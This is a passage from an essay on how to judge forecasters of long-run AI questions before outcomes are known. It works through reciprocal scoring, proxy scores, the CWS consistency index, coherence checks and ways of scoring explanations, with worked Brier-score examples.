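Only the forecasts of deaths without new policies could be checked against outcomes. They were much too low, even though proven forecasters had worked for two weeks and were all paid to agree with one another. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

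We can't check the policy rankings in the same way, so Karger and colleagues compare them with later research, which partly agrees. Both the teams and a study of 114 European areas found little benefit from banning only large gatherings. But the teams ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several studies found weak evidence for such orders, perhaps partly because real orders were less strict. Even full agreement would be weak evidence of good judgment because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, forecasters could simply find the best available paper and report its results.

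In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants admitted that they had sometimes not reported their exact beliefs. They put the average difference at 15%. That is small, but these forecasters had little reason to expect the other team to see COVID-19 very differently, whereas people on opposite sides of the AI debate know that they disagree.

### Whether the method works for AI

The best argument for using reciprocal scoring on long-run AI questions is that the answers would usually go unscored otherwise. People who answer a survey about 2100 are in much the same position as the control group, since their answers won't affect what they earn. If the prospect of a score makes them read more and think longer, their forecasts will probably improve.

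The evidence for using these scores to choose whom to believe is much weaker. The assumption that hard work leads everyone to the same answer is false for AI. After four months of work, the XPT's experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about extinction from AI. Someone who shared the experts' view would score very well against a panel of those experts and worse against a panel of the superforecasters, so the organiser's choice of panel would partly determine who looks good.

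A panel that agrees can also be wrong. The XPT's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and it did win. If an organiser had scored people against that figure in 2022, someone who also said 2.3% would have had a perfect score, and someone who said 30% would have had a penalty of (0.30 − 0.023)², or about 0.08. Once AI had won, their Brier scores would have been 0.95 and 0.49 respectively, where lower is better. These scores are calculated from the group's forecast and are not tournament results, but they show that the method can penalise the better forecaster when the group is badly wrong.

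Karger and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 proposal that teams may agree because they share misconceptions. They suggest pairing every long-range question with one about other people's answers, and checking how well people's 2022 forecasts of each other predict forecasts about the world in 2023 or 2024. They hypothesize that skill at predicting other people fades more slowly than skill at predicting events.

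A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested something similar for prediction markets. To forecast an event in 2100, people today would bet on the market's price in 2026, people in 2026 would bet on its price in 2031, and so on until the outcome is known. Scoring people's judgment against a later panel is better than scoring it against today's, because the later panel has more evidence. Someone who was unusually confident in 2022 that AI would win Olympiad gold would have scored well if the panel had come to agree by early 2025. But people could also score well by predicting a change in fashionable opinion, and a panel in 2031 could still be badly wrong about 2100.

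### The people who predicted others best

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that XPT participants with higher intersubjective accuracy, or skill at predicting what other forecasters will say, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI. People sometimes cite this as a reason to believe the lower estimates.

It would be a reason if predicting other forecasters' answers about AI required the same skill as predicting AI. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, and this alone could produce the result. Suppose the median estimate of some risk is 1%, and two participants each guess that everyone shares their estimate. If their estimates are 0.1% and 15%, their guesses are wrong by 0.9 and 14 percentage points. The first participant looks far better at understanding other people, although both did the same thing. Since estimates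 can't go below zero, people with high estimates can miss the median by much more than people with low ones.

Social knowledge could also affect scores. Superforecasters know many other superforecasters and have seen how they answer unusual questions, which helps them predict a median answer but not what an advanced AI system will do.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no such pattern in actual accuracy on the resolved XPT questions. A more useful analysis would check whether the people who best predicted others' forecasts in 2022 were also more accurate on those questions, especially the ones about AI, though even a positive result would cover only three years.

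Asking people to predict what each opposing group would say might be a better test. Karger and colleagues describe work on China policy by Scoblic and others, who identified four schools of thought and argued that the best forecasters could predict each school's forecasts. A tester could ask people what a panel of worried AI researchers and a panel of sceptical superforecasters would each say about the same events. Someone who can't do this probably doesn't understand one side's arguments. Even a perfect score, though, wouldn't show whether someone can judge which side is right.

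### Closeness to the crowd

A proxy score also uses other people's forecasts, but forecasters don't have to predict them. They forecast events as usual, and the tester measures how far each forecast is from the crowd's average. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho mostly use a version called the expected Brier score in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*. It is the Brier score a forecaster should expect if the crowd's probabilities are correct.

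In their example, someone gives himself a 15% chance of finishing his dissertation by the end of the year, and a crowd gives him 25%. If he finishes, his Brier score as defined earlier is (0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225, and if he doesn't, it is 0.15² = 0.0225. Weighting these by the crowd's probabilities gives

0.25 × 0.7225 + 0.75 × 0.0225 ≈ 0.198.

The expected score for a forecast f and a crowd forecast c equals (f − c)² + c(1 − c). The second term is the same for everyone who answers the question, so only a person's distance from the crowd affects the ranking.

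Himmelstein and his colleagues tested this in five rounds of forecasts, three weeks apart, on subjects such as the 2020 US election, the price of Bitcoin and COVID-19. Among the 175 people who took part in every round, average proxy scores correlated at 0.66 with average Brier scores. When the researchers split the questions into two sets, proxy scores on one set predicted accuracy on the other almost as well as accuracy on the first set did.

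A tester can identify good forecasters after a single round, before any question has resolved. In each later round, the person with the best proxy score so far was roughly as accurate as the average of a much larger random group. This was the same person every time, so the result might have been luck, and the researchers also drew people at random from the top 50. These people did well too, mainly because they rarely made very large errors.

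Proxy scoring works because a crowd's average is usually more accurate than most of its members. But it can't identify anyone who is better than the crowd, because the best score goes to a person who copies the crowd exactly. In the AI Digest survey, proxy scores on the FrontierMath question would have picked out people who were nearly right, because the median forecast was nearly right. On revenue, the median was about half the outcome, so anyone who forecast the true figure would have looked like a poor forecaster until the year ended.

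Forecasts about transformative AI have no past outcomes to show which of these cases they resemble. Proxy scores would also be much less useful if testers paid participants for scoring well, because a participant who knew the crowd's forecast could copy it.

### Rating the same case twice

Other methods need only one person's answers. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* (Shanteau, Weiss and colleagues, 2002) and *Empirical assessment of expertise* (Weiss and Shanteau, 2003) develop an index for fields where nobody knows the right answers. They argue that experts must distinguish between different cases and treat similar cases alike. A doctor fails the first requirement by giving every patient the same diagnosis, and the second by giving the same patient a different diagnosis every week.

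The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index divides discrimination by inconsistency. To calculate it, a tester has someone rate each of several cases at least twice. With two ratings per case, discrimination is twice the variance of the cases' average ratings, and inconsistency is the average variance of the two ratings of each case. A person who answers at random usually scores around 1, and higher scores are better.

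Suppose Dana and Erik each rate the danger of four AI systems from 0 to 100, then rate them again a month later. Suppose also that the table lists the systems from the least to the most truly dangerous.

| System | Dana's ratings | Erik's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with a human face that folds laundry | 80, 82 | 10, 30 |
| Chatbot that acts as a sympathetic friend | 60, 58 | 30, 50 |
| Program that controls a city's power supply | 30, 32 | 50, 70 |
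| Program that rewrites and runs its own code unsupervised | 10, 8 | 70, 90 |

Dana's averages are 81, 59, 31 and 9, so her discrimination is 2 × 2,984/3, or about 1,989. Her two ratings of each system differ by 2 points, which gives an inconsistency of 2 and an index of about 995. Erik's averages are 20, 40, 60 and 80, which give a discrimination of about 1,333. His inconsistency is 200, so his index is 6.7.

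Dana scores nearly 150 times better than Erik on this measure, but her ordering is exactly backwards because she very consistently rates systems by how human they seem. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* gives the example of an astrologer whose reasoning is consistent but unrelated to performance. Weiss and Shanteau themselves present the index only as a "partial definition of expertise" and treat discrimination and consistency as necessary characteristics of an expert.

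One attempt to use the index for judgments of risk had discouraging results. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the danger in flying scenarios that involved weather. In the first of their two studies, the groups' scores didn't differ significantly, and flight experience was unrelated to the index. A measure of skill at judging danger in flight should probably separate pilots from geography students, though the pilots may have been no better at this task, since experience is a poor guide to expertise in many fields.

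It's also hard to test the consistency of long-run AI judgment by repeating a question. If the tester asks again after a day, people may remember their first answer and repeat it. After nine months, as in LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact, they may have changed their minds for good reasons, which would count as inconsistency in the index. Fictional scenarios like the ones above avoid the second problem, since news about real AI systems needn't change how dangerous an invented one is.

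### Checking that probabilities fit together

Coherence checks look for contradictions between a person's probabilities. The chance of extinction can't be higher than the chance of a catastrophe that includes it, and the chance of transformative AI by 2040 can't be higher than the chance by 2050. We can show that a person who breaks such a rule is doing worse than she could, even without knowing the outcome.

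Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 30% chance by 2040 and a 20% chance by 2050. If she replaced both with 25%, her average Brier score would improve whatever happened:

| Arrival of transformative AI | Score with 30% and 20% | Score with 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 0.565 | 0.5625 |
| Between 2040 and 2050 | 0.365 | 0.3125 |
| After 2050 or never | 0.065 | 0.0625 |

This is a rare case in which we can criticise a long-range forecast with certainty. But two of the three improvements are tiny, so a small contradiction is weak evidence that her numbers are far from the truth.

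Less obvious contradictions may be more revealing. A tester can ask a person for each probability in a conditional tree like the one described earlier, which implied a 7.4% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070, and separately ask her for the overall probability. If her answers in the tree also imply 7.4% but she gives 20% as the overall probability, at least one of her numbers doesn't reflect what she believes.

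Even people who design such trees can produce inconsistent numbers. Karger and colleagues' 2022 proposal uses one tree to illustrate good questions and another to illustrate useless ones about baseball. The first implies a 27.5% chance that annual world economic growth will exceed 15% by 2045, and the second gives a 15% chance. The numbers are only illustrative and the trees weren't meant to be compared, but a forecaster who gave both sets of numbers would have contradicted herself.

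Himmelstein and colleagues list coherence among the factors that predict accuracy, which is some evidence that the two are related. But coherence is easy to learn. A participant who knows about the checks can use a spreadsheet to make her numbers agree, which would improve her score without improving her understanding of AI.

### Judging questions and explanations

Someone who isn't an especially good forecaster could also help others understand AI by asking good questions or explaining the evidence well. Karger and colleagues want to score both skills. They score questions with the evidence ratio described earlier, and they would have one team write a conditional tree and another team predict the forecasts on it. They suggest that teams first practise on games such as Battleship, where a computer can calculate the most informative next question.

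One proposal is to score explanations by how much they improve readers' accuracy. Each reader makes a forecast, reads the explanation and forecasts again. The explanation's score is the average drop in the readers' Brier scores. If a reader moves from 20% to 50% and the event happens, her Brier score falls from 0.64 to 0.25, so the explanation scores 0.39. If the event doesn't happen, her Brier score rises from 0.04 to 0.25, so the explanation scores −0.21. An explanation that misleads readers therefore scores lower than one that doesn't change their forecasts, which scores zero.

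This is a sensible way to find people worth reading, but it requires a known outcome. For forecasts about 2100, a tester could measure only how much an explanation changed readers' minds, and a misleading explanation might change them most. A tester could still score someone's explanations of next year's AI progress and treat the result as weak evidence of how useful their long-range arguments are.

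The XPT was a partial test of this approach. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a process designed to encourage explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. But few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. If readers don't change their forecasts, every explanation scores close to zero and the tester can't tell good ones from bad ones. Some participants blamed the format. One had forgotten most of the details by the time feedback arrived, and another would have preferred calls to long comment threads.

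For questions, the closest thing to a test is McCaslin and her colleagues' comparison of new and popular AI questions (described earlier). It relied on what forecasters expected to learn, so we'll have to wait for outcomes to find out whether people who write high-scoring questions know what matters.

### Ruling people out

A person who repeatedly contradicts herself, even after a chance to correct her numbers, isn't a reliable source of probabilities, whatever turns out to be true about AI. Neither is someone whose CWS index stays near 1 on fixed scenarios, because her ratings depend more on the day she gives them than on the scenario. Both methods can disqualify a judge, but Dana would pass them.

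Testers shouldn't disqualify people because their long-run AI forecasts are far from the crowd's. A large gap is a good warning sign on questions where the crowd has been right before, such as next month's oil price, but the crowd's main errors on AI so far have included expecting too little progress. A tester could reasonably ask an outlier to explain their forecast and then judge the explanation.

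Reciprocal scoring and proxy scores are the only methods here that could help identify an expert, and only if we already know that the panel or crowd is good at the kind of question being asked. Nobody can establish this for transformative AI, for the same reason that nobody can establish it for an individual. Even with a good panel, a high score would show that a person can match the panel's judgment. That would help us find more people like its members, but not someone who understands AI better than they do.
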